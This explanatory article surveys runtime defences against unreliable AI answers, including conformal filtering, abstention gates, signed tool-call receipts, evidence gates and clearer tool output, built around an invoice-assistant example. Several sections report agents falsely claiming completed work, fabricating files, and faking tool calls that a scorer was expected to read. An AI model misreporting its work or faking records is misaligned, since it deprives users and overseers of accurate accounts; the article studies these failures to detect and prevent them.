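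False alarms also add up within a reply. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a report of 20 true claims has about an 88% chance of at least one flag. A runtime that blocks the whole report on any flag would block most such reports. The runtime has to act on individual claims instead, or require a stronger signal before it blocks anything.

A verifier that returns a probability makes the second option possible. Do Rosario and Atef kept only the 35% of claims on which Jev was most confident, and Jev passed 2.1% of the unsupported claims among them instead of 23.2%. The other 65% need some other treatment. Do Rosario and Atef picked their cutoffs on the same claims they used for scoring, which tends to make the result look better than it is, and a cutoff chosen this way has no guaranteed error rate on new claims.

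### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, a method of choosing the cutoff to guarantee a maximum error rate. The user picks this rate, α, such as 5%, and the method ensures that the chance of a released answer containing any false claim is at most α.

The method needs a score for each claim, such as a verifier's probability, and a set of past answers in which somebody has labelled every claim true or false. For each past answer, it finds the lowest cutoff that would have removed all the false claims. Suppose an answer has four claims that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is false. The cutoff has to be 0.6, and only claims that score above it are released. This keeps the first two claims but also removes the fourth, which was true.

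With n labelled answers there are n such cutoffs. The method sorts them from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 answers and α = 5%, k is 95. To see why this works, imagine also knowing the lowest safe cutoff for the new answer. If the new answer resembles the old ones, its cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all the cutoffs. So there is at least a 95% chance that it is no higher than the chosen one, and in that case every released claim is true.

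The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the filter then deletes more text, because some false claims will score highly and push the cutoff up. The guarantee is relative to the labels, so if the person or model that labelled the old answers made systematic mistakes, the filter will reproduce them.

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) gives the formal condition, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. If the kind of question changes, this condition no longer holds and the guarantee can fail, as calibrated confidence did between TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

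Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all questions. If 80% of the questions concern the ledger and the filter never fails on them, it can fail on 25% of the contract questions and still meet the target. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes later work that extends the guarantee to separate groups of questions.

### How much text is lost

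*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies the method to systems that search in several rounds, each building on the last. Rehman and Yeh tested it with two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers were free of unsupported claims. Filtering with a target of 95% raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%.

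Most of that improvement came from empty answers, which count as successes because they contain no false claims. At a target of 95%, the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and between 10% and 51% of answers had any text left. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on real search queries, about 10% of answers had text left, and only 72% of those were fully supported. The filter met its target across all answers, but a user who received a non-empty one had much less than 95% assurance. At a target of 90%, the filter kept 20% to 60% of the claims, which is more usable but still a large loss.

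Two features of the experiment make the losses look worse than necessary. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 answers at a time, so for the 95% target k is 30 and the strictest of the 30 cutoffs applies, which a single awkward answer can set. Their score also measures how similar a claim is to the retrieved text in wording and topic. "A late fee applies after 14 days" would score almost as high as the same sentence with 30 days, so a cutoff that removes the first will often remove the second too. A verifier trained on entailment should separate them better.

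In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of claim scores, including those from entailment classifiers, and all of them lost many true claims at high factuality targets. Larger language models weren't reliably better scorers than small ones. A classifier with 184 million parameters matched or beat them in most comparisons, with far less computation. Chen and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b needs more than 100 times as much computation as the classifier, although their own estimates give about 29 times per call. Asking the larger model for five scores per claim, as they did in other experiments, would account for the difference.

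They also deliberately violated the assumption in two tests. In the first, they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. A company that changes the model behind an application can therefore lose the guarantee without noticing, even if the questions stay the same. In the second test, they replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones. The share of answers without a false claim fell sharply as they replaced more claims. Calibrating on answers that contained enough similar false claims restored the share but left many more answers empty.

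Filtering also causes problems when claims depend on each other. If the runtime deletes "the invoice is 40 days overdue" but keeps "so a late fee applies", the reader gets a conclusion without its reason. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies the threshold earlier, favouring whole answers whose claims score well together instead of deleting sentences from a finished answer. It reports more useful output than filtering at the same target, especially when the claims are strongly connected. This direction seems more promising, since the main weakness of conformal factuality is that it leaves so little to read.

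### Combining an instruction with a gate

All the methods so far judge the claims in a draft. An approach that requires fewer resources is to tell the model to abstain when it lacks evidence, and to add a gate outside the model in case it answers anyway. Hintsanen (2026) tested this combination in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*.

The gate never judges whether the answer is true. It computes three numbers between 0 and 1. A is how far three answers to the same question agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the gate rephrases the question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

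$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

which happens when the average of the three is below 0.45.

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions in five groups of ten. One group came with enough evidence to answer. In the other four, respectively, the evidence contained no answer, two sources conflicted, the text was related but lacked the answer, and the user insisted on a confident reply. The table shows the percentage of all 50 questions on which each model answered when it should have abstained, or gave a wrong answer.

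| Model | No control | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 | 6 | 24 | 4 |

With both controls, the rate was 0% to 4%. On GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the instruction alone had already reached 0%, so the gate could not lower the rate further. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate made a difference of one question. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o also each abstained needlessly on one of the ten answerable questions (10%), too small a sample for a reliable rate. The instruction caused these abstentions, and they remain when the gate is added because either control can block an answer.

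A second test used 100 questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo only 62 times. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from every model, and the combination did the same. Hintsanen takes this as evidence that the gate provides a minimum level of abstention whatever the model's ability. Much of this result follows from the formula, because C is zero without supporting text, so A and P must add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2 for an answer to pass. The same rule would block many correct answers that a model gives from memory.

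The gate did worst when sources conflicted. It let GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answer 70% of those questions, because each model consistently answered from one source. If the assistant received both the old clause with 14 days and the amendment with 30, it might answer 14 three times, in words taken from the contract, and the gate would pass it. The instruction caught all of these cases on the two better models. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for contradictions between the sources, which wouldn't depend on the model's answer.

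The combination needs about 22 model calls per question, and Hintsanen presents it as a proof of concept. All three models come from OpenAI and were already old when the study appeared. Newer models may follow the instruction more reliably, which would reduce the need for the gate even further, but the study has no data on newer models.

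## Proving that a tool call happened and what it returned

The invoice assistant told the finance team that reminders had been sent, but it never called the tool that sends them. The ledger rows can't disprove this claim, but the runtime can look up whether a reminder tool ran. This check requires recording each call where the model can't alter the record, then comparing the record with what the model says it did.

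### How often agents misreport their work

Current models often misreport long and tedious work. In OverclaimBench, the test suite from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, twelve models were asked to review sets of files, such as a code repository before a release. All the files fit in the models' input, and every tool worked. A file counted as opened if the model received even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 35.9% of all runs, it did so and still explicitly claimed a complete review. Agents that made this false claim missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

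The researchers used large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary work. They do suggest that training hasn't solved the problem. OpenAI reported reducing such claims in its o3 model by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the runs they left incomplete.

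The figure is lower for customer-service tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of those they told the customer that the job was done. That is about 6% of all conversations and more than a third of the failures. The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to justify the claim in its written reasoning instead of checking it.

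Asking a second model to read the conversation is a poor way to catch these claims. When Advani let each method flag 10% of conversations, the best model judge found 13% of the false reports, because judges treated a confident closing message as a sign of success. A simple classifier trained on word patterns found 72%, but half of its flags were wrong. Neither method checks the database, and Advani recommends comparing the agent's actions directly with the stored data when the stakes are high.

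Other tests obstruct or pressure the agent. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with problems such as broken tools. Agents guessed results and fabricated files, and changing the prompt helped only a little. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), a coding agent's instructions included a penalty for honestly reporting unmodified code. The agent understood the defect but overstated how much of the work it had finished.

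*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 coding sessions from real use. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer wanted, but this figure doesn't show how many sessions were affected. According to the study, tool calls and file edits can also happen outside the chat log, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing ran. A useful record therefore has to cover every way the agent can act.

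### A receipt for the invoice query

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a system that builds such a record from receipts in six steps. A receipt is a signed record, made by the runtime rather than the model, that a given tool call ran with a given input and output.

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime executes it.
2. The runtime computes a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data gives a different code.
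3. Rules written for that tool extract the number of results and key facts, such as names and prices.
4. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key and stores it in a ledger of receipts for the session.
5. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key. It writes its answer and labels each claim by source, for example as direct tool output or as an inference, and cites a receipt where it has one.
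6. The runtime compares the claims with the receipts and shows the user how far it could verify them.

The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies knowledge by how a person acquired it. They let the system mark "this customer seems to be in difficulty" as an inference without having to call it verified or false.

The receipt for the invoice query would look like this, with made-up times and an invented tool name.

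| Field | Content | In the printed signature formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `r1` | Yes |
| Tool | `ledger_query` | Yes |
| Input hash | Code for "unpaid, due before 7 October 2026" | Yes |
| Output hash | Code for the 20 rows | Yes |
| Result count | 20 | No |
| Extracted facts | Total 18,400 euros; status "chased" | No |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 09:12 | Yes |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |

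The runtime can now check the reply against the ledger of receipts, which contains only `r1`.

| Claim in the reply | What the runtime finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 invoices are overdue | `r1` has a count of 20 | Passes |
| They total 14,800 euros | `r1` has a total of 18,400 | Mismatch |
| Reminders were sent | No receipt from a reminder tool | No proof |
| All are marked as chased | `r1` has the status "chased" | Passes |
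| A late fee applies after 14 days | No receipt for the contract | No proof |

The count of 20 and the "chased" status pass here too, because a genuine receipt shows only what the tool returned.

Looking up the cited receipt catches the claim about reminders only if the receipt doesn't exist. The assistant could instead cite `r1`, a genuine receipt for a ledger query. Basu's check compares counts and facts, but his description includes no rule against accepting a ledger query as proof that an email went out. A developer can add such a rule with a short list that links each kind of action to its tool, so that "reminders were sent" requires receipts from the reminder tool.

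A receipt from the right tool may not be enough, because a call can run and fail. NabaOS's receipts have no separate field for the outcome, but those in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) record whether the call executed, whether it succeeded, and any error code. For the 20 invoices, the runtime could then require 20 successful calls, or one call whose output lists 20 accepted messages. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) also ties each claim to the sequence of calls that preceded it, so a reminder sent at 10:00 can't support a claim made at 09:30.

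### What the signature adds

NabaOS signs with HMAC, a standard method that combines data with a secret key to produce a code. Only someone with the key K can produce the right code. The formula printed in the paper is

$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{identifier} \mid \text{tool} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{time})$$

According to the formula, a faulty program could change the stored result count from 20 to 143 and the signature would still match, although Basu writes that such a change would invalidate it. Changing the total wouldn't invalidate it either. The runtime could detect the changed count by recounting the original output, if it kept a copy, because the signature does cover the output's hash, but signing every field would be simpler.

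The signature hardly matters for an honest mistake like the one about reminders, because an ordinary log that the model can't write to would show equally well that no reminder tool ran. Signatures become useful when the record passes through places where someone or something could change it. The OverclaimBench paper cites an extreme example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, which the agents expected a scorer to read.

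Anyone who can check an HMAC signature also has the key needed to forge one. The company would therefore have to trust an outside auditor with the key, or the auditor would have to trust the company's own checks. *Epistemic Guard* instead uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can make. It also adds each receipt to a hash tree, which produces one short code that depends on all the receipts. An auditor who kept an earlier code could use it to detect later changes to the receipts it covers.

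Commercial support for signing is limited. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of runtime controls for models, found signing in the products of two of four vendors. Anthropic, for instance, signs blocks of Claude's reasoning. When an application sends a block back, Anthropic's servers can confirm that Claude wrote it. The survey notes that this kind of signing lets the provider check continuity and integrity but doesn't let third parties verify where a call came from. It also doesn't prove that the company's mail server accepted a reminder, so the program that sends the email has to supply that evidence.

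### How well NabaOS detected errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 each contained one of six kinds of error, with 200 for each kind. The table gives detection rates in per cent for NabaOS and three alternatives: a trained classifier, a method that asks the model twice and flags differences, and a set of text patterns.

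| Injected error | NabaOS | Classifier | Asking twice | Text patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never ran | 94.2 | 65 | 38 | 20 |
| Wrong count | 87.6 | 71 | 52 | 45 |
| Wrong fact | 89.1 | 68 | 41 | 30 |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3 | 72 | 55 | 15 |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Source never fetched | 78.4 | 58 | 48 | 12 |
| **Reported overall** | 91 | 68 | 45 | 35 |
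| **False alarms** | 4 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| **Added time** | 12 ms | 50 ms | 3–5 s | 2 ms |

A fifth method, which measured how similar each claim was to the tool's output, detected 52% of the errors, with 18% false alarms. If NabaOS's rates held in practice and 50 of 1,000 replies contained an error, it would raise about 84 flags. A little over half of them would be right, compared with roughly 30% for the example verifier that checks claims against text.

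But the reported figures are inconsistent. With 200 scenarios for each kind of error, the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87.2%, not 91%. The text patterns average 24.5%, not 35%. None of NabaOS's six rates corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 200. For example, 94.2% would be 188.4 scenarios. Some form of averaging could explain this, but Basu doesn't describe any. The 12 milliseconds also can't cover every check in the table. NabaOS may have to fetch a cited web page again to check whether it exists, and Basu says such checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds.

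Basu calls the check for invented tool calls deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Looking up a nonexistent receipt should therefore catch every invented call, but NabaOS missed 5.8% of them. The misses probably arise before the lookup, when a program has to work out from ordinary prose which claim the model is making and which receipt it cites. Basu attributes part of the lower detection rate in Chinese to a similar problem, in which the software misread some large numbers because Chinese groups them in ten thousands.

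The injected errors also suit the method. To simulate an invented tool call, Basu inserted a reference to a receipt that didn't exist, which is what the lookup checks for. A real assistant is more likely to write "reminders were sent" without citing a receipt. The alternatives had no ledger, so the comparison mainly shows that a record of what ran is useful. A better test of NabaOS would compare it with an ordinary unsigned log, which might do just as well.

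Some checks depend on the model labelling its own claims. Claude supplied the labels in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open models in 85%. NabaOS treats a response without labels as entirely ungrounded, so users would see a warning on 8% to 15% of replies whether or not they were correct, well above the 4% false alarm rate. A model can also mislabel an inference as tool output, which helps explain the lower detection rate of 82.3% for that kind of error. The checks for wrong counts and nonexistent receipts don't depend on the labels, so a developer should build them first.

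NabaOS can't issue receipts for tools that run outside its runtime, such as a web search on the model provider's servers. For these, Basu proposes fetching cited pages again, repeating calculations, checking that dates are consistent and consulting a second source. These checks can show that a result is plausible or reproducible, but not that the agent obtained it the way it described.

### Proving which model ran

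Zero-knowledge proofs offer a much stronger mathematical guarantee about a different question, whether a computation ran correctly. Someone can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing its private data. Basu describes two systems that apply this to language models. zkLLM proves that a specific model produced a given output, and zkAgent extends the idea to agents. He says zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model normally, and zkAgent takes minutes per query.

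The proof would show only that the named model, given this input, produced the sentence "reminders were sent". That sentence could be false even if the model computed it correctly, so even an instant proof wouldn't help the finance team. It would help a customer who suspects that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model, which a receipt for a ledger query can't detect. An application that faces both problems could use both methods.

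### Evidence before a task counts as done

Receipts let the runtime check a claim after the model has written it. The runtime can also specify in advance what evidence a task must produce, and mark the task as done only if that evidence exists. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) applies this to agents that run machine-learning experiments. These agents may report "94.3% accuracy" when no results file exists.

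EviBound has two gates. Before the experiment, the approval gate checks a contract that lists the required run identifier, files, measurements and final status. It rejects placeholders such as "TBD", and three agents must approve the contract. After the experiment, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program that logs experiments. It checks that the run exists and has finished, that every required file is there and, if the contract requires it, that the measurements fall within a set range. A failed task can go back for repair at most twice at each stage. For the reminders, an equivalent contract would require an accepted message for each of the 20 invoices.

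Chen ran eight tasks once each on three versions of the system, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model.

| Version | Verified tasks | Reported false claims | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking the model to check itself | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 26 minutes |

The first row looks worse than it is because that version didn't have to log any evidence to MLflow, so the missing evidence doesn't prove that the agent failed to do the work. The second row is also misleading. Chen defines a false claim as one that the system accepts without evidence, but the case studies show that the verification gate blocked both of the claims counted as false. By that definition, the verification gate alone also had no false claims. (The paper gives 5 verified tasks in one table and 6 in another.)

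The approval gate therefore helped by stopping badly specified tasks before they wasted time. It may also stop tasks that could have been completed. It blocked one task because of placeholders in the contract, which Chen counts as a success, but the version without an approval gate completed and verified the same task. The full system took 8.3% longer than the version with no gates. That overhead is hard to reconcile with another breakdown in the paper, in which running the tasks takes only 40% of the time.

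One run of each task is not enough, because the agent may behave differently next time. Chen argues that one run is enough because the evidence either exists or doesn't, but this is true only of the lookup. If the system let through false claims on 30% of tasks, a test of eight tasks would still find none about 6% of the time. No experiment is needed to show that the gate rejects runs without the required files, since it must do so if its code is correct. The experiment should have measured how often the files exist but have the wrong contents, and how often the gates block good work, but eight tasks are too few to estimate either rate.

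### Conditions before and after each call

A multi-step task can go wrong long before its final check. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a precondition that must hold before the tool may run and a postcondition that must hold before the system accepts its result. The idea comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for reasoning about whether programs are correct.

For a reminder tool, the precondition might be that the invoice exists, is overdue and has a customer email address. The postcondition might be that the mail server accepted the message and returned a message number. ToolGate adds the result to a separate store of trusted facts only if the postcondition holds. If the server reports an error, ToolGate does not add "reminder sent" to the store.

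Liu and colleagues removed the checks in turn and measured the average success rate, as a percentage, on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tools.

| Checks in use | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each call | 57.0 | 38.0 |
| After only | 52.5 | 34.5 |
| Before only | 46.2 | 30.9 |
| Neither | 37.6 | 27.2 |

The check on results helped more than the check on requests. Together they rejected 29.4% of attempted calls, 17.6% before they ran and 11.8% afterwards. The most common reason was a made-up value or item, such as an invalid identifier, at 8.4% of all calls, followed by an empty result at 6.3%. But an empty result can be correct. If no invoices are overdue, the ledger query should return nothing, and a condition that rejects this would send the agent looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

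These results measure whether tasks were finished, not whether they were reported honestly. ToolGate can keep a failed reminder out of its trusted facts, but the model still writes the final answer, which can say that the reminder went out. To catch this, the runtime would have to compare the answer with the trusted facts, as NabaOS does with receipts. Someone also has to write the conditions for every tool. *Contract2Tool* (2026) notes that earlier work usually assumes these conditions already exist, and studies whether software can learn them from evidence of how tools behave. A learned condition could be wrong, so a company should have a person review it if the tool sends letters to customers.

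### What a reviewer can't tell from the output

Suppose the assistant now really sends 17 reminders, gets a successful receipt for each, and reports that the job is done. The report is correct if the finance team asked for reminders only on invoices above 500 euros and 17 qualify, but false if the team asked for reminders on all 20 invoices. The reply and receipts are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who sees nothing else can't tell whether the report is correct.

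Waks and Glocker (2026) argue in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* that some failures in AI-generated research can't be detected from the finished package alone. A missing file matters only if the approved plan required it, but a rule that looks only at the package must give the same verdict whether or not it was required. They propose a study contract, an approved plan that the agent can read but can't change without new approval. The contract lists the expected runs before any begin. If it lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the report must account for all 24, and repeating a failed run doesn't change the total.

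The researchers tested this on eight pairs of study packages they had written themselves. Each pair had a sound version and one with a planted fault. A rule-based checker that had the contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, judged the packages without the contract. Across 144 faulty cases, the models flagged 104, declined to decide on 32, failed to return a verdict on eight and called none sound.

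Between 16 and 18 of the models noticed each fault visible in the package, such as a claim that went beyond the evidence. But only two noticed a missing description of how the data had been divided, and only one a missing results file. This fits the argument, although the comparison was unequal by design. The checker had the contract and a rule written for the particular fault, while the models had neither and followed an instruction to abstain when they lacked information. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that the test can't separate these effects, and the work is not peer-reviewed.

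The runtime can apply the same idea to the reminders without a formal research contract. Before the first email goes out, it saves the list of invoices that need a reminder, and afterwards it compares that list with the successful receipts. If only 17 of 20 reminders went out, a claim that all were sent would fail the check. But if the runtime builds the list from the invoice tool's output, the list will contain only 20 of the 143 invoices, and 20 successful receipts will make the job look complete.

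## When the tool's own report is incomplete or wrong

The invoice tool prints "20 found" when 143 invoices match. Every control that compares the answer with this output will accept the wrong count of 20.

Even if the database works perfectly, errors can come from the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text the model reads. If the formatter drops the total, neither the model nor a verifier reading the same text can recover it.

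### Four defects in a working archive

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines the formatters of a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search a digitised archive of 17,807 documents. The tools worked, but their output was misleading in four ways.

- Scope: a search within a document covered at most the first million characters of each field. When it found nothing, it printed "Searched the FULL text". In seven documents, at least one word occurred only beyond the limit.
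- Completeness: a search by date fetched at most 20 documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)". For the year 1920, 4,772 documents matched.
- Uncertainty: a tool estimated a match's page number from its position in the text, but printed the number as if it were exact. A code review caught this before release.
- Identifier source: documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and the output didn't show which one a number came from. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. The assistant once cited a document number as a scan, which gave users a working reference to the wrong item.

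### What clearer wording changed

Jeffries built 40 test cases, ten for each defect, and wrote two versions of the tool output for each case. The misleading version for 1920 began "Found 20 document(s)", and the clear one began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each case five times with each version, making 1,200 runs in total. Jeffries used eight cases to refine the grading, so the main results for the agents cover the other 32.

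In a separate test using all 40 cases, Jeffries wrote one false answer per case and asked three verifiers whether each version of the tool output supported that answer. Each defect had ten cases, so this gave 30 verdicts per defect for each version.

| Defect | Answers with unsupported claims: misleading wording | Clear wording | Verdicts accepting a false answer: misleading wording | Clear wording |
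|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Identifier source | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Clear wording about scope, completeness and uncertainty reduced unsupported answers by 62 to 92 percentage points. With that wording, three verifiers each rejected all 30 false answers that they had accepted without it. Clear wording about identifier source reduced unsupported answers by only 6 percentage points.

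The 62% for completeness probably understates the problem. An answer passed if it said "the search found 20 documents" and counted as an error only if it gave 20 as the total for the whole archive. Many users would take the two statements to mean the same thing.

The clear versions also mixed facts with instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In a scope case, the misleading output included explicit permission to tell the user that the word wasn't in the transcript, while the clear output included an instruction not to. For identifier source, one clear output only changed `[1064]` to `[doc:1064]`, with no instruction. The small improvement there may show only that such a short label is easy to overlook.

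The study's only author works on the one system it covers, and the cases come from defects already known in that system, so the rates don't show how common such defects are elsewhere. The models also had to answer from one tool result, whereas a deployed assistant could request the next page. Still, the result for completeness is hard to doubt, because no reader could work out 4,772 from a text that mentions only 20.

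### Supported and correct

Jeffries tested whether it helps to ask verifiers if an answer is correct instead of if it is supported. The test used 46 false answers that the agents had written from tool output with scope or completeness defects. Two verifiers judged each answer. They were asked either whether it was supported or whether it was correct, and saw either the tool output alone or the output plus the missing facts. The table shows how often they accepted the answers.

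| Question | Tool output only | Output and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is it supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is it correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking verifiers whether an answer was correct didn't help when they lacked the facts. Giving them the facts helped only partly when they were still asked whether the answer was supported, since a verifier could reasonably judge the answer by what the assistant had seen. False acceptance reached zero only when verifiers had the facts and were asked about correctness. The test contained no true answers, so it doesn't show how many of those the verifiers would have wrongly rejected.

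A runtime that has the missing total should also give it to the model before the model writes the answer. The verifier then doesn't have to catch an error that the formatter caused.

### Sources that are out of date

A tool can also accurately return a document that no longer applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models with genuine guidance that had once been right. In a stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. For two open models, the document alone overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers, rising to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow it. Telling a model to rely on the supplied documents, which is meant to stop it inventing facts, can therefore make this error more likely.

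Adding dates to the documents only partly solves the problem. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same question and the same old document, but dated the question either before or after the guidance lapsed. With dates alone, the models changed their answers only slightly. When the text also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. Labelling the old late-fee clause "in force until 3 March 2026" is therefore more useful than giving the date it was signed.

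Such a field can do harm if it is wrong. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested verifiers on 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* Each verifier saw an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. When also given a correct record of replacements, the verifiers caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each verifier caught.

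| Verifier | No record | Record lists the standard as in force | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Replacing "in force" with the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not restore the lost catches. The warning restored them for three of the four verifiers, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that had been amended but not replaced by a newer one, up from none before the warning. The differences between models are uncertain because there were only 24 cases, but every verifier did worse with the faulty record than with no record. If nobody has checked whether a contract clause still applies, its status field should therefore read "unknown", not "in force".

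### Sources that disagree or are wrong

Suppose the runtime retrieves both the old clause with 14 days and the amendment with 30. Many checks accept a claim if any supplied document supports it, so they would pass either figure. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each claim with each document, and flags a conflict when one document supports the claim and another contradicts it.

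In one experiment, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote short reports on 100 topics from web pages that disagreed, for instance about whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were in conflict. With detailed instructions to hedge and point out disagreements, the range was 50% to 56%.

These figures probably overstate how often the models ignored a disagreement. The sentence "One source recommends infinite scrolling and another advises against it" is balanced, but splitting it into separate claims can produce two that each take one side. The method is still useful for finding conflicts that somebody needs to resolve.

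Counting the documents on each side is a poor way to resolve a conflict. When Liu and colleagues reported detected conflicts back to four models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. But one model abandoned its correct answer, that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, because several pages stated that chewing gum was illegal. For a contract, the runtime can apply a fixed rule that the latest amendment in force overrides earlier text, however many copies of the old clause the search returns.

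Sources can also agree and be wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones. On average, 14 models repeated the wrong answer 68% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, tested on a subset of the questions, did so about half the time. Trusting a search is often sensible because it supplies facts the model doesn't know, but those four models also repeated the wrong answer on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

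In tests with web search and with a tool that runs code, only 4.2% of the models' answers that repeated a wrong result included a warning to the user. Some models omitted the warning even after detecting a problem. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated a wrong search result, its reasoning summary mentioned a conflict 62.8% of the time, but none of those answers included a warning.

Prompts and labels helped only a little. Across six models, an instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced how often the models repeated wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. Labelling the results as low-reliability and telling the models to consider the label reduced it to 70.3%.

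### What the invoice tool should print

Jeffries recommends that tools report what they searched, whether they shortened the list of results, which values are estimates, and which numbering system each identifier belongs to. The results on outdated sources suggest adding the time of the data and, for documents, the period they apply to. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) includes omitted filters and wrong units among the errors that can leave a tool result looking normal, so the output needs fields for filters and units too. For the invoice query, the output could begin with these fields.

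| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Records searched | All customer invoices in the ledger |
| Filter | Unpaid, due before 7 October 2026 |
| Matches | 143 |
| Rows returned | 20, limit reached |
| Total of all matches | 131,560 euros |
| Total of rows returned | 18,400 euros |
| Estimated values | None |
| Identifier type | Invoice number |
| Time of data | 7 October 2026, 09:12 |

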